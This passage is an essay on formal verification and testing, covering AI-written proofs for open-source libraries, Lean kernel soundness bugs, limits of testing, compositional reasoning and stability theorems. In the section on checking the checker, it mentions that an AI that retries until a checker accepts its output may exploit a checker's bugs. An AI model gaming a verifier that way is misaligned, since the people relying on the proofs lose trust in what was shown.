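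The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that its roughly 8,500 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof was about 165,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years by the team's estimate, which is more effort than most software projects could spare.

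Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, which are small programs that pass random data to part of a library and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are roughly 2^512,000,000.

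Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 19 lines for each line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions.

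Anthropic said that the work took a few weeks. At the seL4 team's pace of about 8,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take about 22,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the labor saved, because people write shorter proofs than Claude does. The library specifications were also much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, while a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass a no-crash proof. However, the original seL4 proof relied on the C compiler being correct, and the library proofs do not, because they are about the compiled program. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format, which is a more demanding specification than not crashing.

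Looking for a proof also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a block of memory. When a library needed a fix, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

### What the library proofs assume

The library proofs cover a program running alone, in a single thread, with a fixed memory limit. They use a model of a RISC-V processor and a model of how Linux responds to the program. RISC-V is an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The programs are *statically linked*, so each contains all the library code it uses. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

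*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of a routine that tests whether two pieces of text are the same. The version in musl, a simple C library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc calls it before the program's main code starts.

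Leip's group began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a security property of a complete x86 program linked to glibc. But the program is statically linked and single-threaded, and the theorem assumes that the processor matches one specific model, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, which a reader might not expect of a "formally verified" program, but it requires every run that gets past start-up to end as specified.

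Code that a proof doesn't cover can still have bugs. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million fuzzing runs on a version of zlib that Claude had helped to write and prove correct in Lean, another proof assistant. The runs found no memory errors in the program itself, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. Leip cites this kind of gap as a reason to verify the finished binary, which includes all such code.

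The specification also needs checking. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is an ordinary program, so the two could only be compared by running them. OpenNET reports that they agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

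As proofs take less effort to produce, this kind of checking becomes a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct, and that the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but takes little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

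### Who checks the checker?

Nobody reads 180 million lines of proof, so we have to rely on the program that checks them. Rocq and Lean both limit what has to be correct to a small core program called the *kernel*. Other parts of the system may search for proofs, guess or call an AI model, but the kernel has to accept the result. A bug in those parts can waste time, but a bug in the kernel can let through a proof of something false. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel can then accept a proof of any statement.

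This happened to Lean in July 2026. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted by skybrian, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the problem, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the kernel had failed to check part of certain nested data types. The corrected version came out the same day. On 2 August Brossard (2026) described the flaw on a public security mailing list, in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, and included a proof that 0 = 1.

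The usual defence is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so Lean's developers told people who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. They also promised to invest in more independent checkers.

Lean's developers later fixed another kernel bug, and this time nanoda had accepted the false proof too. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof. Otherwise, if one proof contained the number 0 and another proof of the same statement contained the number 1, extracting the numbers would show that 0 equals 1. The kernel has a guard against this, but a badly formed expression could sometimes get past it. The developers believe that lean4lean,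 a third checker, does not have the bug.

None of these bugs affects the library proofs, which use Rocq, but those proofs depend on Rocq's kernel in the same way. Like von Neumann's majority votes, running several checkers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. People who write a second checker often work from the first one's design and can repeat its mistakes. An AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its output may be more likely than a human mathematician to find such a mistake, whether or not anyone intends it to.

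## What can a finite number of tests show?

Chip makers test every chip they sell, even when they have proved the design correct, because a speck of dust in the factory can break a wire in one chip but not the next. They also test the design, usually in simulation, to find the engineers' mistakes. Tests catch broken wires far more reliably than design mistakes, because engineers can list in advance most of what a broken wire might do.

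### Factory defects

Each fault on the usual list is a single wire stuck at 0 or 1, whatever the gates around it do. Every wire has two of these *stuck-at faults*, so a circuit with a million wires has two million, and the list grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit.

Take a circuit with three inputs, whose output is 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1. It has five wires: the inputs, a middle wire from the AND gate to the OR gate, and the output. Four of the eight possible inputs expose all ten faults:

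| *a*, *b*, *c* | Correct output | Faults that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | *a*, *b*, middle wire or output stuck at 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | *a*, *c*, middle wire or output stuck at 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | *b*, *c*, middle wire or output stuck at 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | *c* or output stuck at 0 |

Programs generate such tests. For each fault, they search for an input that puts the opposite value on the wire and lets the difference reach an output. This is an equivalence check between the working circuit and the broken one, and if no such input exists, the fault is harmless. Most chips have memory, so designers add a test mode that links the flip-flops into a long chain. The test equipment can then shift in any state, run one clock cycle and shift out the result.

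*Coverage* is the share of listed faults that the tests detect. If a fraction *Y* of chips have no defects and the coverage is *C*, a standard estimate of the share of bad chips among those that pass is $1 - Y^{1-C}$. When 80% of chips are good, this gives about 2,200 bad chips per million that pass at 99% coverage, and about 220 at 99.9%. Real defects also include touching wires and slow gates. Stuck-at tests happen to catch many of these, and chip makers add other tests for the rest.

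### Design mistakes

Nobody has a similar list of the mistakes an engineer might make, so a design could be wrong on any set of inputs. *Digital Systems Analysis for Assessing Trust of Critical Information Systems* (Ruthruff, 2013) calculates that trying every input of a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers would take more than 580 years at one test per nanosecond. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 input pairs, and testing them all at that rate would take about 10^22 years. If the adder gave a wrong sum for only one pair, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 3 × 10^29 of finding the error.

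Software testers also measure coverage, but they usually mean the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. A line that computes 1/(*x* − 3) works in a test with *x* = 5 but fails when *x* = 3, so tests can run every line of a program and still miss a bug.

Armstrong and Mayo (2017), in *Scientific Approaches to Cybersecurity*, describe circuits that a program had evolved to recognise a password, outputting 1 for one string of bits and 0 for all others. Some of the 32-bit circuits made no errors in 1,000 random tests, yet model checking showed that they accepted wrong passwords. A thousand tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%, but 0.3% of all 32-bit strings is about 13 million. Random strings were also a poor choice of test. Mayo (2012), in *Applications of Complexity Science to Digital Systems*, tried every input on a 16-bit version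 and found that errors were most common among strings close to the real password.

### When nearby inputs give nearby outputs

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US missile defence programme because he was convinced that nobody could make its software trustworthy. One reason he gave in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) is that tests make it easier to trust traditional engineering products than software. Parnas argued that a system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. Early digital systems had few enough states to test them all. Computer hardware has far more, but much of it repeats small parts that engineers can test exhaustively. Software is not continuous and has little repetition.

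Continuity alone is too weak for this argument. *Robustness of sequential circuits* defines a system as uniformly continuous if for every positive ε there is a positive δ such that input changes smaller than δ change the output by less than ε. This guarantees that δ exists, but a tester also needs to know how large it is. The *Lipschitz constant* *L* is the largest factor by which the system can magnify a difference between two inputs, so a tester who knows *L* can set δ to ε/*L*.

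Suppose a device has one input, ranging from 0 to 1, and its output must never exceed 5 volts. Suppose also that the output changes by at most *L* volts per unit change in input. If the tests are 2ε/*L* apart, every input lies within ε/*L* of a tested one, so its output lies within ε of a measured output. With *L* = 10 and ε = 0.1 volts, the spacing is 0.02, and 50 tests at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99 cover the range. If none of them gives more than 4.9 volts, the tests and the value of *L* together prove that no input can give more than 5.

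With ten inputs, the same grid has 50^10 points, or about 10^17. Testing them all would take three years in a simulator running a billion tests a second, or three billion years in a laboratory running one a second. Here the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. If *L* refers to straight-line distance instead, the grid has to be finer and the total rises to about 10^22.

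Arranging the tests differently doesn't reduce the number needed. Each test covers a cube with sides of 0.02, and filling the whole range of inputs takes 50^10 cubes. With fewer tests, some input lies outside every cube, and a device with the same *L* could exceed 5 volts there and still pass every test.

Knowing more about the device can reduce the number of tests needed. If a device with ten inputs responds linearly, eleven measurements determine its response completely. If the output rises with every input, one test with all inputs at their maximum is enough to find the highest output. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that engineers can gain confidence in a system by designing it for more stress than it will meet in service. They add that this requires the system to behave continuously and engineers to know what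 counts as stress, and that neither condition normally holds for software.

The value of *L* has to come from the system's equations or construction, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between two measured points. A program also has a Lipschitz constant, because any function with finitely many possible inputs has one. But if the program's output can jump across its whole range from one input to the next, the grid has to include every input.

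### How chaos enlarges the grid

Parnas's argument also fails for some continuous systems. Consider a rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 2*x* if *x* is at most one half, and with 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The result depends continuously on *x*, with *L* = 2. Each step doubles small differences, so *L* is 2^*n* after *n* steps. Predicting the result to within 0.1 from a grid of tests therefore takes 5 × 2^*n* tests, which is 10 for one step, 5,120 for ten steps and about 5.6 × 10^15 for fifty.

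In a chaotic system that evolves continuously, *L* grows at least roughly as fast as $e^{\lambda t}$, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, *L* doubles about every 0.8 units of time. This growth matters for predicting the exact state, but other questions can stay easy. For example, we can tell from the formula, without any tests, that the rule above always gives a number between 0 and 1.

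### Are digital designs chaotic?

Armstrong and Mayo argue that digital systems are usually chaotic in a similar sense, because changing one bit of a program or its input can produce a very different result. Part of the evidence is Mayo's experiment with 20-element adding networks. The Sandia researchers sampled networks at random and kept those that got every sum right after 20 steps. They then gave each element a 1% chance of error at every update, or about four errors per run.

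A network whose elements averaged 1.5 inputs finished with an average of 0.10 wrong output bits, and one whose elements averaged 2.5 inputs finished with 0.73. Random guessing would get one of the two output bits wrong on average.

The dividing line is at two inputs because, if an element follows a randomly chosen rule, changing one input changes its output half the time. Elements with *k* inputs each also feed *k* others on average, so one wrong bit leads to about *k*/2 wrong bits a step later. Errors shrink by a quarter at each step with 1.5 inputs, and grow by a quarter with 2.5 until they fill the network. The Sandia group later replaced the count of inputs with a more precise measure called *influence*, which also reflects what each element does. If the average influence is above 1, errors tend to spread. *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks* (Seshadhri, Vorobeychik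 and colleagues, 2011) develops the mathematics behind this measure.

The experiment shows that connectivity can determine whether errors spread through a random network, but it is weak evidence about the circuits people design. Mayo called it a toy example in a 2012 talk, and an engineer would build the same adder from two gates. The errors were also introduced in elements inside the network, while the inputs stayed the same. Mayo suggests that these errors can represent untested states as well as faults, but the experiment did not compare the outputs for neighbouring inputs.

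Ruthruff, Armstrong and Mayo also placed two real circuits on the influence scale. An off-the-shelf design for CORDIC, a method of calculating functions such as sines, was above 1, and Score, a prototype processor that Sandia built to be easy to analyse, was below 1. Two circuits are too few to show what is typical, and digital functions vary in how much their output changes when one input bit changes. Changing one input bit of SHA-256 changes about half of its output bits, while changing the lowest bit of one of an adder's inputs changes the sum by 1.

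Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015), in *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, suggest building systems in which errors die out, so that passing a test would be better evidence about untested inputs. They hypothesize that formal methods already lead to such designs. One of their examples is CompCert, a C compiler developed in Coq. Random testing found hundreds of errors in mainstream compilers but none in CompCert's core. But that core has a correctness proof, which would explain the result by itself.

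### Billions of hours

Statistical testing doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. Testers draw random inputs from the distribution the system will face in use and count the failures. The number of tests depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, not on the number of inputs or states, so the method works for both programs and amplifiers. Some guarantees for neural networks also rely on random sampling.

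If a system fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in $10^9$ hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a limit ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

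Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer from another direction. They take an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has seen $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 1% chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

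Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause the most failures appear first and the rest take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its first six bugs were removed. The program would meet their limit on the failure rate only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

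Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, it has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. If the versions fail on the same inputs, that could rise to about one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

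Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that software with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts may then be whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

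### What the hours assume

These calculations assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Suppose a program fails on one kind of input, which appears once in every 10^12 tests. If a new customer sends that kind of input once in every million, the failure rate rises a million-fold even though the program hasn't changed. An attacker who knows about the failure can send that input every time.

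*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates how narrow the assumption can be, using a safety monitor for a driverless car. Salako and Muhammad count only decisions made under fixed conditions, such as dry urban driving by day at 10 to 15 metres a second with one version of the software, and treat the next speed band as a separate case. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the monitor was right. If it makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so assessors have to reconstruct it. Salako and Muhammad also find that when logs don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, assessors can dangerously overestimate a system's reliability, even if they try to use the logs cautiously.

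The calculations also treat the tests as independent, although a car's successive decisions on the same stretch of road have much in common. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected reliability claims.

A test of practical length can therefore support a very strong claim only alongside other evidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The seL4 team finished its proof in 2009.

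Even a modest doubt about the other evidence can account for most of the risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight, as claimed, but the other 10% have one of 10^-2. A passenger boarding a new type without knowing which kind it is would face a risk of about one in 1,000. That risk would fall as the type completed safe flights. If the accident probability of the unsafe types is unknown, the worst case after 1,000 safe flights is that they crash about once in 1,000 flights. The passenger's risk would then be about 4 in 100,000, still 400 times the certified figure.

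## When do guarantees about parts carry over to the whole?

Engineers prove a processor correct in stages instead of reasoning about all its transistors at once. They prove a statement about a small part, then use that statement, rather than the part's internals, to reason about the next larger part. This is called *composition*, and an adder shows how much work it saves.

A *full adder* is a circuit of a few gates that adds three bits: *a*, *b* and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It outputs a sum bit *s* and a new carry *c′*, and its specification is $a + b + c = 2c' + s$. Eight tests cover every case. A 64-bit adder can be 64 full adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next. Multiply the equation for column *i* by $2^i$, counting from column 0, and add up all 64. Each carry between columns then appears once on either side and cancels, which leaves

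$$A + B + c_0 = 2^{64}c_{64} + S,$$

where *A* and *B* are the two numbers and *S* is the 64-bit sum. Eight tests and a line of algebra have covered all 2^128 input pairs. The designers of the rest of the processor need to know only that the adder adds, and programmers need to know only what the "add" instruction does.

Guarantees about parts hold only under certain conditions. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out that a logic circuit will not give a proper output if an input wire's voltage is halfway between 0 and 1. Proofs about programs likewise assume that memory changes only when something writes to it.

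### Assume and guarantee

Write $\langle A\rangle\, C\, \langle G\rangle$ for the claim that component *C* satisfies the guarantee *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption *A*. The simplest rule for combining two components is

$$\langle \text{true}\rangle\, C_1\, \langle A\rangle \;\text{ and }\; \langle A\rangle\, C_2\, \langle G\rangle \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle \text{true}\rangle\, C_1 \parallel C_2\, \langle G\rangle .$$

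Let $C_1$ be the counter that never goes above 5, and let $C_2$ look up the counter's number in a table with entries 0 to 5. The counter satisfies *A*, "the number is at most 5", with no assumptions. Given *A*, $C_2$ never reads past the end of the table, so the combined circuit never does either.

Parts often depend on each other. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. If *a* starts at 12 and *b* at 18, *b* drops to 6, then *a* drops to 6, and both processes stop. In a more realistic version, the first process copies *b* and subtracts the copy a moment later. This is correct as long as *b* does not change while *a* is larger, which the second process ensures. Verifying the first process requires only this fact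 about the second, but verifying the second requires the matching fact about the first, so the argument is circular.

Circular arguments of this kind can go wrong. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, one process keeps setting *c* to the value of *d*, the other keeps setting *d* to the value of *c*, and both variables start at 0. Each variable stays at 0 if the other does, and both do stay at 0. It is also true that each eventually becomes 1 if the other does, but neither ever becomes 1.

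"Always 0" can only fail at a particular step, and one process would have to break it first. A process that copies a 0 cannot do that. "Eventually 1" never fails at any particular step, so there is no first failure to rule out. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each guarantee to hold until after its assumption has failed. For the two processes, the proof is an induction over time:

- At step 0, *c* and *d* are both 0.
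- If *d* is 0 up to step *n*, then *c* is 0 up to step *n* + 1, and the same holds with *c* and *d* swapped.

Clocked circuits suit this argument because a flip-flop's output depends on what the other parts did in the previous cycle. Without flip-flops, the argument can fail. For example, if two gates that each copy their input are connected in a ring, each outputs 0 if its input is 0, but the ring can also hold a 1 indefinitely.

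Several sound circular rules cannot derive every true property of a combined system, as Namjoshi and Trefler show in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*. Somebody also has to find the assumptions that the rules need. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) observe that invariants are complicated mainly because every step of the entire system has to preserve them, so they look for invariants one component at a time. Working by component does not always make a proof easier, as Lamport suggests in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

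### Continuous time has no next step

A guarantee about a continuous system cannot hold "one step longer" than its assumption, because continuous time has no steps. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) gives an example of the problem this can cause. A component's output *x* starts at 0 and grows at the rate √*w*, where *w* is its input. If the input stays at 0 (the assumption), so does the output (the guarantee). Connecting the output to the input gives $dx/dt = \sqrt{x}$. One solution stays at 0 forever, but another is $x = t^2/4$. In the second solution, the assumption and the guarantee both fail at every moment after time 0, so there is no first moment of failure for an induction to rule out.

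The argument holds if the connection has any delay. If the output takes a time *T* to reach the input, the input is 0 until *T*, so the output is too, which keeps the input at 0 until 2*T*, and so on. The argument also holds without a delay if the growth rate has a finite Lipschitz constant, which √*w* lacks because its slope at 0 is infinite. For such systems, Saoud and colleagues proved that invariants of the parts combine into an invariant of the whole, even when the parts are connected in a loop.

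Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems*, apply this kind of result to a model of 100 small generators, each with power lines to six others. The specification requires every generator's voltage to stay between 47.2 and 48.6 volts. Its control rule makes a generator at 47.2 volts supply 13 amps. Its local load draws at most 12 amps, and its neighbours can only add current because their voltages are at least as high. Its voltage therefore rises. At 48.6 volts, the generator absorbs 1 amp, and the load and neighbours can only draw more, so its voltage falls.

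With two such checks per generator, 200 checks prove the specification for the whole network, and each new generator with the same limits adds two more. Cherkaoui Dekkaki and colleagues also proved that if the network keeps every voltage within its limits under all allowed loads, every local check succeeds. Local checks therefore give the same result as checking the whole network, provided that the specification sets separate limits for each generator.

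### Loading and accumulated error

The generators affect each other, and the proof works because each generator's equation includes the current that flows to its neighbours. An analog designer who leaves out that current can reach a wrong conclusion about the whole from correct statements about the parts.

Two equal resistors in series form a *voltage divider*, which halves the supply voltage at the point between them. With a 10-volt supply and two 10-kilohm resistors, the output is 5 volts. Connecting a second, identical divider to that output gives 2 volts, not the 2.5 volts expected from halving twice. The second divider adds a 20-kilohm path in parallel with the first one's lower resistor, and together they act like a single 6.67-kilohm resistor. This lowers the first divider's output to 10 × 6.67/16.67, or 4 volts, which the second divider then halves.

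Engineers call this effect *loading*, and biologists who connect genetic parts call a similar problem retroactivity. Engineers usually prevent loading with a *buffer amplifier*, which copies a voltage while drawing almost no current. If a buffer with an input resistance of 10 megohms sits between the dividers, the first gives 4.9975 volts and the second about 2.499. Logic gates already avoid most of this loading because the input of a modern transistor is insulated and draws almost no steady current. Connecting more gates to an output mainly slows that output, which designers allow for when they set the clock period.

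Buffers do not stop errors from building up. If each of 100 amplifiers in a chain has a gain of 1.01 instead of 1, the final output is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times the correct value. This is the worst case. If each gain is randomly 1% too high or too low, the errors partly cancel and the final error is typically about 10%.

A chain of the made-up inverters from earlier behaves differently, because each passes on only a tenth of a small disturbance. If every wire picks up 0.1 volts of interference, the errors at successive inputs are at most 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on. However long the chain, they stay below 0.112 volts, well under the 0.40 volts the inverters tolerate. In a chain of analog amplifiers with a gain of exactly 1, the same interference could add up to 10 volts after 100 stages.

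Analog designers can start with less noise, but halving the noise in a precision analog circuit takes about four times the power, according to ACM Queue. Random noise grows about tenfold over 100 stages, so compensating for it would take about 100 times the power in every stage. In a digital circuit, power grows only slightly faster than the number of bits.

### Loops of continuous parts

In a feedback loop, the parts are supposed to affect each other, so buffering is not enough. Control engineers have several conditions under which a loop of well-behaved parts is itself well behaved. A simple loop to try them on is

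$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + x.$$

Each variable drifts towards its input, which is −*ky* for *x* and *x* for *y*. The feedback opposes any change when *k* is positive and reinforces it when *k* is negative. Solving the equations shows that the loop settles to zero exactly when *k* is greater than −1.

The *gain* of a component is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. In 1966 George Zames proved the *small-gain theorem*, which states that a loop of stable components is stable if the product of their gains is below one. Here each variable's drift has a gain of 1 and the multiplication by −*k* has a gain of |*k*|, so the condition is |*k*| < 1. The loop is also stable for *k* = 4, but the theorem can't be used to show this because gain doesn't reflect whether the feedback opposes or reinforces a change.

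Saoud and colleagues derive a version of the theorem from assume-guarantee contracts. Suppose a component's output returns as its input and is at most γ times the largest input so far, plus a constant β. If the input has stayed below $a = (\beta+\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, for some small positive ε, then the output is at most $\gamma a + \beta = a - \varepsilon$. A continuous output therefore cannot reach $a$, because it would first have to pass through the values between $a - \varepsilon$ and $a$. Since ε can be as small as we like, an output that starts within β/(1 − γ) never exceeds that bound. With γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the bound is 5.

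Without a bound on the gain, a loop can fail completely. In another of their examples, *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its input. *x* stays finite at all times for any given continuous input. But if a loop feeds *x*² back as the input, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) prove a small-gain theorem for the safety of large networks that needs the gain condition only near the boundary of the safe region.

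*Passivity* takes the direction of the feedback into account. A component with input *u* and output *y* is passive if it has a stored energy *S*, never negative, such that $dS/dt \le uy$. It can release energy it has stored or received, but it cannot create any. When two passive components oppose each other in a loop, the energy that leaves one enters the other, so the total cannot grow. For the test loop with positive *k*, the total is $S = (x^2 + ky^2)/2$, and

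$$\frac{dS}{dt} = x(-x-ky) + ky(-y+x) = -x^2 - ky^2 = -2S.$$

The energy dies away for every positive *k*. When *k* is negative, the feedback reinforces changes and the passivity argument does not apply.

| *k* | Does the loop settle? | Small gain | Passivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | no | no verdict | no verdict |
| −0.5 | yes | stable | no verdict |
| 0.5 | yes | stable | stable |
| 4 | yes | no verdict | stable |

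A delay does not make a signal larger, so a loop that meets the small-gain condition stays stable however long its signals take to travel. Passivity does not guarantee this, because a delay is not passive. With *k* = 4, delaying the signal from *y* to *x* by more than about 0.6 units of time makes the loop's oscillations grow. So although a delay repaired the circular proof in the square-root example, it can also destabilise a working loop.

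A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories converge exponentially under the same inputs. A contracting system therefore cannot be chaotic. In the test loop, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equations as *x* and *y*, so for positive *k* it shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $e^{-t}$. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) shows more generally that two contracting systems remain contracting in a loop if, after suitable rescaling, their effects on each other are equal and opposite. It uses such rules to combine small stable recurrent neural networks, whose outputs feed back into them, into larger stable ones.

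Guarantees carry over more easily to chains. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (2026) states that a chain of contracting systems is contracting at any length if each system has a bounded effect on the next. But contraction only removes the effect of differences in the starting state, and lasting errors in the input remain. In a chain of 100 stages that each follow $dx_n/dt = -x_n + 1.01x_{n-1}$, the chain is contracting, but a constant error of 1 in its input becomes an error of 2.7 at the end, as it did with the amplifiers.

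Engineers who lack equations for the parts can sometimes use measurements instead. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* covers methods that learn a safety certificate for each part from data, then combine the certificates using gain or energy conditions. Some of the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Where to cut a fluid

A 64-bit adder connects to the rest of a processor through 129 input wires and 65 output wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. A modest simulation of a fluid might divide a cube into 100 × 100 × 100 cells. Cutting the cube in half exposes 10,000 cells on each side of the cut, each with a pressure and three components of velocity, for a total of 40,000 continuous quantities per side. Using smaller pieces doesn't help, because a larger share of each piece's cells is on its surface. In a block of 10 × 10 × 10 cells, 488 of the 1,000 cells are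 on the outside.

A large interface is manageable if a simple assumption about it is enough to prove the guarantee for each part. In a solid block with no internal source of heat, every region warms or cools its neighbours. But if a region starts below 100 degrees and its surroundings stay below 100, the region does too. The limit therefore carries over from the regions to the block, much as the voltage limits did for the generators.

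A speed limit does not carry over from one region of a fluid to the next. Water that enters a narrowing pipe at 1 metre per second leaves at 2 metres per second if the pipe's cross-sectional area halves, so water can enter a region below the limit and exceed it inside. A proof that rules this out would need assumptions about the pressure and the direction of the flow, which depend on regions further away. Pressure changes travel through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so in a slow flow distant regions affect each other almost at once.

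The small-gain theorem is little help for turbulent flow, because neighbouring regions push on each other equally hard and nothing keeps the product of their gains below one. Contraction fails too, because nearby trajectories separate. Energy arguments still work, because the work one region does on its neighbour just transfers energy between them, and viscosity only turns motion into heat. These arguments can bound the total energy of the flow, but not how much of it gathers in one place.

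## Is proof possible in principle when the state is continuous?

Somebody had to devise the arguments that bounded the thermostat's temperature and the generators' voltages. For a circuit with finitely many states, no such argument is needed, because a search through the states eventually answers any reachability question. A problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm stops with the right answer on every input. Reachability is decidable for finite circuits, but for systems with a continuous state it is decidable for some classes and undecidable for others.

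### A clock with six regions

A *timed automaton* has finitely many modes and some clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition between modes can depend on how a clock compares with a whole number, and it can reset the clock to zero. For example, a lamp might have a button and one clock, *x*, which counts seconds. Pressing the button when the lamp is off makes the lamp dim and resets *x* to 0. Pressing it again while *x* is below 1 makes the lamp bright. When *x* reaches 2, the lamp switches off.

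The clock can take infinitely many values, but they fall into six *regions*: 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. Take two values in the same region, such as 0.3 and 0.8:

- Both give the same result in every comparison with 1 or 2, so they allow the same transitions.
- A reset sends both to 0.
- As time passes, both go through the same later regions in the same order. One reaches 1 after 0.7 seconds and the other after 0.2, but no transition depends on that difference.

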